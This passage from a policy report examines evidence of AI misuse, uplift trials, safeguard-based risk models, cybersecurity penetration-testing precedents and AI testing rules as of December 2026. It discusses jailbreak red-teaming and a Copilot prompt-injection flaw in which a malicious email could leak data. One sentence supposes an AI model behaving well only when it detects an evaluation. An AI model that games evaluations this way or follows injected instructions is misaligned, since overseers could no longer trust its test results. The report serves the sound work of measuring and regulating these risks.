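One explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows what to do with one's hands.

A second team, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) that the models had often given wrong advice at a design step that requires no laboratory skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded at that task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right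 materials and the right method, so the success rate among people with a workable design was 12 in 29, or 41%.

Current models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable design and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the design right may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, the trial's low uplift may not hold for late-2026 models, and a new trial could settle the question better than a reanalysis. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also writing for SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as a defence. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

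In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial writes that the result led several people to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. But the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. Trials this thorough will therefore usually describe models that newer ones have overtaken. The co-author proposes running them about twice a year to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do. This would suit closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but not models whose weights are already public.

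The trial also tested only novices. Experts may gain more from AI because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 without it, although no plan was fully workable. That trial had 33 participants and no laboratory work. A trial of experts working on new weapons would be closer to the worst case but much harder to run. According to the METR post, experts are difficult to recruit, and success is hard to define when nobody has done the task before.

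### Is faster access to known information uplift?

GAO was worried about speed rather than new information. Speed can matter even if a determined plotter would have found the information anyway, because people who face a long task may give up or get caught before they finish.

Suppose 5% of the remaining plotters drop out for one of these reasons each week. About 19% would drop out during four weeks of planning and 49% during thirteen weeks, but less than 1% in a single day. If an AI cut the planning to a day, between 1.2 and 1.9 times as many plans would be finished, even if it supplied only information already in a library. The dropout rate is invented, but the example shows that an AI can provide real uplift with information that is already known.

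Researchers can measure this kind of uplift. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. A similar trial could replace GAO's "weeks or months" with a measurement by giving the same planning task, with a harmless goal, to people with and without AI.

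Speed helps an attacker only if the faster work is good enough. In the laboratory trial, the AI group requested materials for one task sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Saving planning time also matters less to someone with a lasting grievance and plenty of time than to someone acting on impulse.

### What is known about misuse outside tests

Developers can see some real misuse on their own systems, and several publish reports about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware sellers and state propaganda bodies. These cases are strong evidence that people with harmful aims try to use AI systems. The report also tries to judge how much AI added to an operation's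 speed, scale and depth. Without a comparison group, that judgement depends on an estimate of what the same people would have managed without AI.

Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they can't show how common misuse is. They also include only what the company detected, so they would leave out a skilled attacker who looked like an ordinary customer. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases involved Anthropic's newest and most capable models. That could mean those models' safeguards work, fewer people had access to them, or their misuse is harder to detect.

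The biology cases show how difficult intent is to judge. Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) counts five, all involving scientists. Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*) reports that in one, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus spread more easily. Such research could support a weapon, but ordinary scientists also write grant applications. These users also differ from the novices in most uplift trials, so a policymaker who worries about trained scientists should give the novice trials less weight.

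Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the press. They can show that a kind of harm has happened, but their totals rise when journalists become more interested as well as when harm becomes more common. They probably omit foiled plots and attacks in which nobody noticed the use of AI. Even a well-documented case may not show how much uplift the AI provided. Authorities say that shooters in Florida and Canada used AI to plan their attacks. If so, people do act on a chatbot's help, but these cases don't show that the shooters needed it.

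Knowing what share of requests are malicious would help establish the first part of the chain, but that share is hard to measure because malicious requests are probably rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 90% of these but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 100 million conversations, it would flag 900 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Treating all the flagged conversations, about 0.1% of the total, as malicious would overstate the malicious share a hundredfold. People would have to review a sample of the flagged conversations to correct the figure, and a sample of the rest to find out what the filter missed.

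Even a correct rate would cover only one company's service. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. If better safeguards drive malicious users to such models, the company's rate will fall even though no fewer people are trying to do harm.

### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use one to turn red-team results into a yearly estimate of harm. In simplified form:

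added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the AI system − average chance without it)

For this calculation, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how much time its members spend getting around the safeguards. A separate test estimates the time that attackers would lose to account bans. Under the model's assumptions, an attacker must spend this extra time on top of the work itself. If an attacker would need one month with an unprotected system and the safeguards add two months, the attacker would need three months to reach the same chance of success.

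How much this delay helps depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going. In this invented example, there are 100 attempts a year and the safeguards cost each attacker two months:

| Time before the attacker gives up | Share of attempts | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
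| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **0.86** | **0.43** |

The unprotected system adds 0.73 successes a year and the protected one adds 0.30, so the safeguards remove about 59% of the added risk. They work well against people who give up early but hardly at all against people who persist for a year.

The weakest inputs are those a red team cannot measure. Clymer and colleagues would ask experts to estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does and how likely success is without AI. If 20% of the attackers in the example persisted for a year and only 50% gave up after a month, the protected system would add 0.60 successes instead of 0.30, even though the red-team results would be the same.

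By contrast, ten times as many attempts would mean ten times the added risk, but the safeguards would still remove 59% of it. A regulator can therefore put more trust in such a model's estimate of the share of risk that safeguards remove than in its estimate of the risk that remains. A rule that sets a maximum level of risk depends on the second estimate.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and say that some are false, though a developer can choose cautious values. One assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed. If easy help from AI tempted more people to try, the calculation would underestimate the risk. Another is that attempts are independent, but one published jailbreak could help many attackers.

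The developer would keep testing after release to find new jailbreaks and would fix any serious weakness within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, which would leave enough time for a fix. That result depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help. The researchers say their approach is hard to justify when a few answers could cause serious harm, because the harm could come before the developer could respond.

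They call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than having no model. To use it, a developer must write down how many attackers it expects and how persistent it thinks they are. Outsiders can then challenge those guesses, which they can't do when a company says only that its safeguards make the risk low.

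## How have penetration tests shaped cybersecurity rules?

Sometimes a single penetration test leads a manufacturer to repair a product, or leads an authority to restrict it. Some cybersecurity rules require companies to test themselves regularly, often without defining an acceptable result. Supervisors also pool the results of many tests to learn which weaknesses are common.

### California's review of its voting machines

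Debra Bowen became California's chief elections official in January 2007 and soon ordered a review of the state's voting systems. State law required such reviews periodically and let Bowen withdraw approval from a defective system. According to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*, the review initially covered eight systems. Vendors did not submit four because they expected no county to use those systems after 2007, and another vendor missed the deadline for a fifth. University of California teams examined the other three, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. UC Santa Barbara, whose researchers tested the Sequoia system, said the three systems served 9 million of California's 15.7 million registered voters, in 43 of its 58 counties.

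The 42 researchers had far more access than an ordinary attacker. *California voting systems code review now released* (Blaze, 2007) describes how separate teams studied the source code, read the documents and tried to break into the equipment. Blaze led the group that reviewed more than 800,000 lines of Sequoia's code in a locked room in Berkeley. The red teams worked on the machines in another secure room in Sacramento. Another team checked whether voters with disabilities could use the machines.

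The rules of engagement required the red teams to assume a powerful attacker. Vigna, Kemmerer and colleagues explain in *Security Evaluation of the Sequoia Voting System* that they had to consider both outsiders, such as voters and poll workers, and insiders who could reach every component. They also had to assume that the attacker knew every detail of the system, including its source code. They could not assume that local procedures, such as guarding the machines, would stop anyone.

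Under these conditions, the red teams compromised all three systems (Bishop, 2007, *Overview of Red Team Reports*). On the Sequoia system, they got past the physical and software protections. They also showed that altered software could detect the accuracy test officials run before an election, count correctly during it and miscount afterwards. Passing the test was therefore weak evidence that a machine would count votes correctly in the election. Similarly, an AI model might behave well only when it detects an evaluation.

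The source code reviews made the results more worrying. In *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner concluded that one person with no special access could infect a machine, and that the infection could then spread to every machine in the county. Blaze was struck by how ordinary the flaws were. Most came from elementary design and programming mistakes, and the reviewers found them easily.

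An engineering firm had earlier evaluated the Sequoia system for Alameda County and called it "inherently secure". The firm had found weaknesses, but judged that the county could deal with them through better procedures and network security. It also thought that Sequoia's proprietary operating system made the polling-place equipment harder to attack, whereas Vigna and colleagues found that it made one of their attacks easier to develop. Much of the disagreement, however, arose because the firm counted procedures as protection, while the later evaluation deliberately left them out.

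The red teams had only about five weeks. Vigna and colleagues tested Sequoia's machines from 12 June to 10 July and described their evaluation as incomplete. *Report from Public Hearing on Debra Bowen’s ‘Top-To-Bottom Review’ of Voting Systems* (Levy, 2007), an election campaigner's notes of the hearing on 30 July, records Bishop's explanation that the findings were a lower bound because the teams would probably have found more if they had had longer. The short schedule gave officials less reason to trust components in which the testers found no flaws, but it did not cast doubt on the flaws they had demonstrated.

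### Were the conditions unrealistic?

The vendors and most of the county officials who spoke at the hearing objected to the test's design. Sequoia's representative called it a worst case that gave attackers access they would not have in a real election. The representative added that cameras, audit logs and criminal penalties would make tampering harder, and that the red team had faced no defenders. Hart's representative argued that a fair evaluation would consider how likely each attack was and would judge paper ballots by the same standard. Diebold's representative pointed out that the researchers had tested an older version of its software, but did not know how different the results would have been on the latest one.

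County officials complained that Bowen had excluded the people who ran elections. The president of their association called the review "more about headlines than legitimate science". The California State Association of Counties later said the results were not a realistic evaluation of systems that had already passed federal and state testing, according to Government Technology's *E Vote California Counties Respond to Secretary*. One county official, Freddie Oakley of Yolo County, supported the review.

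Bowen had explained the design at the start of the hearing by comparing the machines to a leaking roof. A tarpaulin or a bucket might deal with the leak, but a roofer first has to inspect the roof without them. The state likewise needed to know how secure the machines were before deciding whether other measures could make up for their faults. Bishop added that the researchers had had no time to assess the procedures of 58 counties, and that good procedures are useless if people do not follow them. Bishop also said that a couple of the attacks took considerable expertise to devise but very little to carry out. The red team's expertise therefore did not show that only experts could use its attacks.

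A few days later, Blaze answered the criticism, arguing from the source code that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in protections did not work properly, and that an attacker could exploit this without unrealistic advantages. Blaze was less confident than the vendors that better procedures could make the systems safe. Blaze thought the systems needed redesigning and was unsure whether any practical short-term measures would be enough.

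The tests refuted the claim that the machines could protect the vote on their own, so the case for keeping the machines depended on procedures that the vendors had not shown to be reliable. The vendors were right that the tests did not estimate the chance that someone would rig an election. To estimate that, Bowen would have needed evidence about how many people might try, how well county procedures worked and how often officials would notice.

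### Bowen's decision

Bowen announced the decisions on 3 August. State law meant that a withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away, and the presidential primary was on 5 February 2008, so there was no time for another round of tests. Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions. The restrictions differed by type of equipment:

| Equipment | Decision |
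|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia electronic voting machines | Counties could use them for early voting and keep one in each polling place for voters with disabilities. Officials had to count every vote cast on them by hand. |
| Hart electronic voting machines | Counties could keep using them with tighter security and audits, but without the limit on numbers. |
| Paper ballot scanners from all three vendors | Counties could keep using them with tighter security and audits. |
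| InkaVote Plus, used only in Los Angeles County | Bowen withdrew approval because the vendor, Election Systems and Software, had not cooperated in time. |

The conditions also required counties to reinstall the software, disable unneeded ports, avoid all modem and wireless connections, and do extra hand counts in close races. If a machine crashed, officials had to take it out of service and check all its votes by hand, according to the digital rights group EFF.

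These choices depended less on whether the tests found flaws than on whether someone could detect and correct the flaws' effects. The red team had found physical weaknesses in both the scanners and the electronic machines, yet Bowen restricted the scanners much less. Bowen preferred systems that voters could understand and officials could audit. Scanners read paper ballots that voters fill in themselves, so officials can recount the votes even if the software is corrupt. The electronic machines also printed a paper record, but that record helps only if voters notice when it is wrong.

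Paper ballots also made the decision less disruptive. Bowen estimated that at least two thirds of voters had used them in November 2006, so most would not have to change how they voted. If nearly everyone had used electronic machines, the same evidence might have led to weaker restrictions or more disruption.

The vendors complied despite their objections. Sequoia said it was disappointed but would make the necessary improvements, and Hart promised to meet the requirements, according to Yahoo! News. The document index of the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* shows that the state revised the conditions for all three vendors before the end of 2007, and Sequoia's again in 2009. InkaVote Plus, which had lost approval because its vendor failed to cooperate with a test, regained conditional approval on 2 January 2008 after its own source code review and red-team test.

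The findings had less effect on federal officials. Several of the California researchers complained that the federal Election Assistance Commission and one of its testing laboratories had disregarded technical findings from state reviews of a voting system (Hall, *CA TTBR Investigators Send Letter to the EAC*). *Primary Election* (Rodriguez, 2026), a March memorandum to county officials, states that California now conducts penetration tests and source code reviews before certifying voting technology. It also lists paper ballots, a ban on internet connections and a manual audit after every election. Several of these safeguards resemble the conditions of 2007, but this does not show that the review caused each of them.

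### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, *Wired* described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, had taken remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter was driving it on a highway. They had told the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, about their work months earlier, and the company had already released a software fix, but owners or dealers had to install it. Three days after the article appeared, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

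A demonstration on one car was enough evidence for such a large recall because the other vehicles had similar software and equipment. It did not show how often criminals would attempt the attack, and the company said it knew of no injuries from one. But the possible harm was severe and a software update was cheap compared with replacing a mechanical part, so it was reasonable to act without knowing the likely frequency of attacks.

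The demonstration had less effect on legislation. Two US senators introduced a vehicle security bill on the day the article appeared, but Congress did not pass it. A manufacturer could fix a particular flaw within days, but a law needed agreement on what all carmakers should do.

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard is a private set of rules that card companies such as Visa and Mastercard enforce through contracts. It applies to shops, payment processors and other organisations that handle card data, although small businesses with simple payment systems may have fewer duties.

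Its full requirements include a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the systems. Testers must try to break in from both outside and inside the network. They can be employees if they are qualified and independent of the people responsible for the systems. The organisation must correct any exploitable weaknesses they find and test again.

The standard does not set a maximum number of successful attacks, so a company can comply after a test that finds many weaknesses, as long as it fixes them and the retest confirms the repairs. The company must also test again after a significant change, because an old result may not apply to a new version of the system.

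### The EU's tests of banks and other financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests (TLPT), in which testers imitate the methods of attackers who might realistically target the firm. This requirement is in Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (European Union, 2022). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) gives the details and explains that an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation. A threat-led test covers the firm's staff and procedures as well as its technology.

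A designated public authority decides which firms must take part. It normally has to include these:

| Type of firm | Main criterion |
|---|---|
| Banks | They are important to the global or national financial system, or belong to a group that is. |
| Payment institutions | They handled more than €150 billion in payments in each of the previous two years. |
| Electronic money institutions | They exceeded the same payment threshold, or had more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding, in each of the previous two years. |
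| Central securities depositories and central counterparties | All of them, because other firms rely on them to hold securities or complete trades. |
| Electronic trading venues | They have the largest national share of trading in a type of instrument, or more than 5% of trading across the EU. |
| Insurers | They pass several thresholds for premiums, reserves and assets. |

The authority can exempt a listed firm whose risks do not justify such an expensive and potentially disruptive test. It can also include other firms, such as providers of crypto-asset services. According to the legislation, only a small percentage of financial firms are expected to bear the cost.

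A firm must normally undergo a test at least every three years, though its supervisor can ask for more or fewer. Each test covers several or all of the functions that the firm considers critical or important. The firm proposes which functions to include and must explain why it left any out, and the authority must approve the scope. The firm therefore has some influence over what the testers look for, but it cannot leave out its weakest function without the authority knowing.

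Before the attack begins, an outside threat intelligence provider usually spends about four weeks studying the firm and the people who might attack it. The provider looks for leaked passwords, vulnerable software, revealing posts by employees and other information a real attacker could find. It also describes likely attackers, their motives and their methods.

The firm then selects at least three attack scenarios, which must cover threats to the availability of a service, the accuracy of its data and the confidentiality of information. At most one can be based on an imagined future threat, so the rest must reflect what is known about current attackers. This answers part of the complaint that vendors made in California, because someone has gathered evidence that the chosen attacks are plausible before the testers try to break into the systems.

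### Twelve weeks in secret

The testers attack the firm's live systems, and the active part of the test must last at least 12 weeks. The firm's security staff, known as the blue team, do not know about the test. Only the firm's management, a small control team inside the firm and the outside participants know. They use a code name for the test where possible, because defenders who expect a test are likely to be more alert than usual.

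Secrecy lets the test measure whether staff notice an attack and how they respond, which California's review did not attempt. It also adds danger, because a mistake could crash a service or damage data. The control team therefore has to assess the risks in advance and can suspend the test. The authority follows each stage, and the testers report their progress at least weekly.

The Commission also sets minimum standards for the testers. An outside team must include a manager with at least five years of experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Their company must provide at least five references. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire people who don't meet some of these standards if it deals with the added risks. Firms can also use their own employees, but at least every third test must involve external testers. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank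 supervises directly, must always use external testers. These rules reduce the risk that a test finds nothing because the testers were inexperienced or had a stake in the result, but they don't show how many flaws a team would miss.

The testers aim for agreed targets called flags, such as access to a particular system. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", which is information or access that lets them continue to the next stage. Otherwise, a strong first defence could use up all the time and leave later defences untested. But reaching a flag with help is weaker evidence that an outsider could reach it, so the final report must record any leg-ups.

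### What the supervisor receives

After the active phase, the testers have four weeks to write a report. It must include the methods and attack routes that failed as well as those that worked. The blue team writes its own report on what it detected. The two sides replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end and discuss what each could have done differently.

The firm then sends the authority a summary. Among other things, it must list:

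- the functions covered by the test and the reasons for leaving others out;
- the flags that the testers reached and those they did not reach;
- the attacks that the blue team detected;
- any leg-ups and departures from the original plan;
- the weaknesses, how serious they were and what caused them.

The summary lets a supervisor see failed attacks next to successful ones, which reduces the selective reporting that makes published success rates hard to interpret. It goes to the authorities but is not automatically made public, and the authority can ask the firm to leave out sensitive information that an attacker could use.

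The firm must separately provide a repair plan that states, for each weakness, the cause, the proposed repair, who is responsible, the expected finish date and what could happen if it isn't repaired. If a firm uses all the time allowed, runs the shortest permitted attack and gets every approval immediately, the process takes about 60 weeks from the first notification. In a three-year cycle, a result can therefore be old before the next test begins.

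### What the attestation certifies

The authority finally issues an attestation, which confirms that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. It gives the dates, the length of the active phase, the functions in scope and whether the firm used its own employees as testers. It also identifies any functions in scope that were not tested and lists the documents the authority examined. Its main purpose is to let authorities in other EU countries recognise the test, so that a bank operating in several countries does not have to repeat it in each.

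A firm can receive the attestation if it followed the test procedure and prepared suitable repair plans, so the document does not certify that the firm is secure. The rules set no pass mark, and the attestation need not include the number of flags that the testers reached. Two banks could therefore both receive one even if testers reached every flag at one bank and none at the other. The authority can issue the attestation once the parties have agreed the repair plans, so it does not certify that the repairs are finished.

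Because the test has no pass mark, a supervisor who wants to judge the bank's security has to read the summary and the repair plan. A firm also has less reason to choose weak testers or an easy scope if a successful attack does not automatically bring a penalty. The Commission describes the test as a learning experience and encourages authorities to keep the officials managing it separate from the firm's ordinary supervision during the test. Supervisors still receive the results, so a firm that expects criticism may still have some reason to make the test easier.

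### Pooling results across firms

One firm's test shows little about the rest of the industry. The Bank of England and two other British regulators combine results from CBEST, a programme begun in 2014 that runs threat-led tests at important financial institutions. For years they shared the combined results only with participating firms, but in 2023 they published them, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

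The regulators' latest report, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (January 2026), again found gaps in basic defences. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* highlights weaknesses in installing software updates and controlling who can log in. These faults are ordinary, like many of the flaws in California's voting machines, but they appeared at some of the most closely regulated firms in the world.

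The regulators used the findings as guidance. A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) notes that the 2025 report introduced no new regulatory expectations. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* encouraged firms to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems, inform senior executives and use the findings in internal audits. Pooling the findings lets a firm learn from a competitor's failure without knowing the competitor's identity.

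Tests may improve security even if they keep finding basic weaknesses, because different firms may take part in different years and testers may get better at finding faults. To measure improvement, regulators would need to follow the same firms, use testers of similar skill, and check whether old weaknesses had returned. The pooled findings also come from large financial institutions that regulators had reason to test, so smaller firms could have different problems.

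The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has published similar yearly analyses of tests at organisations that provide essential services. It analysed 121 assessments for the 2022 fiscal year and 143 for 2023. In both years, testers most often gained access by using a valid account, for example after guessing a weak password. This method accounted for 54% of successful attempts in 2022 and 41% in 2023.

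The percentages show how testers got in when they succeeded, so the fall from 54% to 41% is not evidence that passwords improved. The figure would also fall if testers succeeded more often with another method. A different group of organisations asked CISA for assessments each year, which could have changed the figure too. The stable ranking is more useful than the change in the percentage, since it suggests that many organisations should check their accounts first.

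CISA has mainly turned penetration test findings into advice. In October 2023, it and the National Security Agency published a list of ten common configuration mistakes, drawn from the agencies' tests and other work. The agencies recommended changes for both software makers and their customers. For instance, a manufacturer can stop shipping products with default passwords, which protects even customers who never read the advice.

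### Did tests or breaches lead to the rules?

Test findings led directly to the restrictions in California and the Jeep recall, without anyone having to show that an attacker had already changed an election or crashed a car. In both cases, the evidence concerned identifiable products that someone had the power to restrict or repair. Politics also mattered in California, where Bowen announced the review on the day she took office, before the researchers had found anything.

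DORA's preamble bases the case for a common law largely on inconsistent national rules, duplicated costs and the risk that weaknesses would stay hidden where no law required testing. It does not rely on a particular test that broke into a bank. Experience of testing did shape the method in detail, including the 12-week minimum, because DORA's technical standards follow TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests.

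Real attacks have prompted other cybersecurity rules much more quickly. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down, causing fuel shortages that millions of people noticed. Later that month, the US Transportation Security Administration ordered operators of important pipelines to report cyber incidents and review their defences. A penetration test could have shown earlier that such an attack was possible, but it would not have caused shortages.

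These examples are too few and too prominent to show how often each cause matters. They do suggest that a test can more easily settle a dispute about one product than persuade a legislature to regulate a whole industry. Once lawmakers have decided to regulate, because of a breach or for some other reason, testing becomes a convenient requirement to include in the rules.

### Does mandatory testing reduce breaches?

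There is little evidence that mandatory testing reduces breaches. Tests clearly find weaknesses, and a retest can show that a firm has fixed them. It is much harder to show that the firm then suffers fewer successful attacks than it would have without the testing.

The retailer Target said that it had been certified as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, but thieves stole data on about 40 million payment cards from its systems later that year. The theft shows that compliance does not guarantee security, but testing may still be useful, because companies that never test might suffer more breaches.

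Evidence in favour of the standard can also mislead. Verizon, which investigates data breaches and also assesses compliance, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had investigated over ten years was fully compliant at the time. But investigators search a breached company thoroughly and may find faults that a routine assessment would miss. And if 80% of all companies were out of compliance on an ordinary day, we would expect most breached companies to be out of compliance too. Even if breached companies really were less compliant than others, that would be evidence about the standard as a whole, and penetration testing is only one part of it.

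Comparing firms that must test with firms that need not would also be unfair. DORA's testing requirement applies to large and important firms, which attract attackers and can afford better defences. They may also detect and report more breaches because they monitor their systems closely. Testing could reduce actual breaches while increasing the number that firms discover.

Serious breaches are also too rare for a small study to show whether testing prevents them. Suppose 10% of untested firms had a serious breach each year and testing halved this to 5%. Researchers would need about 435 tested and 435 untested firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year. With 100 firms in each group, they would need more than four years, even if the groups were otherwise alike and the researchers learned of every breach.

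Authorities could get better evidence from the three-year testing cycle by choosing at random which firms go first. They could then compare the firms already tested with those still waiting, and every firm would still be tested eventually. Since breaches are rare, they could also measure how quickly both groups detect a small simulated attack. Faster detection among tested firms would show that they had improved at something that limits the damage from breaches, though it would not prove that testing prevents them.

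## Do AI rules use test results the way cybersecurity rules do?

Lawmakers have begun to require AI tests, but the results will be harder for regulators to compare, rank and follow up than those of penetration tests. When a tester finds outdated software at a bank, public databases usually give the flaw's name, its severity and the version that repairs it, and another list may show that criminals already exploit it. Much less of this information is available for a jailbreak.

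### How cybersecurity names and ranks flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE runs with US government funding, has given publicly known software flaws shared names since 1999. In December 2021, for example, CVE-2021-44228 became the name of a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record their activity. Testers, software makers and regulators could use the name to be sure they were discussing the same flaw, and companies could use it to check whether their own versions had it.

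The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The scorer answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how badly an attack would harm the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. The Log4j flaw scored 10. The base score reflects how easy and damaging an attack would be, not whether anyone is attempting it.

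Companies can find evidence of real attacks in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that CISA began in November 2021. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Federal civilian agencies must then deal with the flaw by a deadline, which was two weeks for Log4j.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a statistical model trained on past attacks to estimate the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Suppose one flaw has a severity of 9.8 and an EPSS probability of 0.2%, while another has a severity of 7.5 and a probability of 40%. A company that can repair only one this week should probably choose the second, because attackers are 200 times as likely to use it. Companies cannot avoid such choices. The CVE programme published more than 40,000 identifiers in 2024, while CISA added only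 186 flaws to its catalogue that year.

These tools have faults too. The first Log4j repair was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own identifier and a severity score of 3.7. Within days, Log4j's maintainers realised the flaw was much more dangerous and raised the score to 9.0. In April 2025, the CVE programme came within a day of losing its funding.

### Attempts to build AI equivalents

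AI products already fit this system when their flaws resemble ordinary software flaws. In May 2025 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, to its catalogue. Langflow was missing a login check, which a software update added. A month later, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker steal a user's data by sending a malicious email. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and fixed it on its own servers.

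The Copilot case shows that an identifier can work even when the problem is how an AI handles instructions. But only one product had the flaw, the harm was a data leak, and one company could fix it. Most jailbreaks are harder to score. CVSS gives a score of 0 to flaws that don't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, and when a chatbot explains how to make a bomb, nobody has stolen data, altered it or shut down a computer.

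Anthropic's proposed severity grades suit jailbreaks better because they reflect how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do with existing tools. But two companies could grade the same jailbreak differently if one compared it with a search engine and the other with rival chatbots. Software makers often score flaws in their own products too, but they publish their answers to the CVSS questions, so outsiders can recalculate the score. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has been developing a system that adds traits of AI agents, such as autonomy, to CVSS.

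Several groups have tried to give AI failures shared names. The AI Vulnerability Database assigns numbers to reported failures, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attack techniques. Naming a technique helps researchers communicate, but a buyer can't tell from the name whether the version on sale is vulnerable to it. The standard flaw reports that Longpre and colleagues proposed would be more useful to buyers if they recorded the exact version.

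The largest gap is in data on exploitation. Developers' misuse reports describe selected cases, and incident databases rely heavily on press reports. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed for NIST how organisations monitor AI systems after release, and found that best practices, validated methods and common terms were at an early stage. Without a shared name for each jailbreak and a count of how often attackers use it, nobody can calculate anything like an EPSS probability.

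### What the rules required in December 2026

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to disclose test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it did not require them to act on those results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when the order was repealed in January 2025.

The table compares that order with the main rules and guidance since.

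| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer test? | Must it disclose results? | Must it act on results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Revoked | No | Yes, to the government | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force and enforceable | Yes | Yes, to the EU's AI Office on request | Yes, by reducing systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force | As its own published framework says | Yes, in a public summary | As its own framework says |
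| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As its own published framework says | Yes, in public transparency reports | As its own framework says |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for developers | No, government agencies run the tests | No | No |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | No | No | No |

### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

The EU has the strictest of these rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires companies to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they identify. Systemic risks are risks that are specific to very capable models and could spread widely. Under the Act's *Recital 114*, testing should happen in particular before a model first goes on the market, and the testers can be the company's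 own staff or independent outsiders. The law sets no maximum attack success rate.

These duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A company can be fined just for blocking an evaluation, as a lawyer explained in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

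The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The delay does not affect Article 55.

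### What the EU's code of practice adds

A company can show that it complies with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. Most leading developers signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

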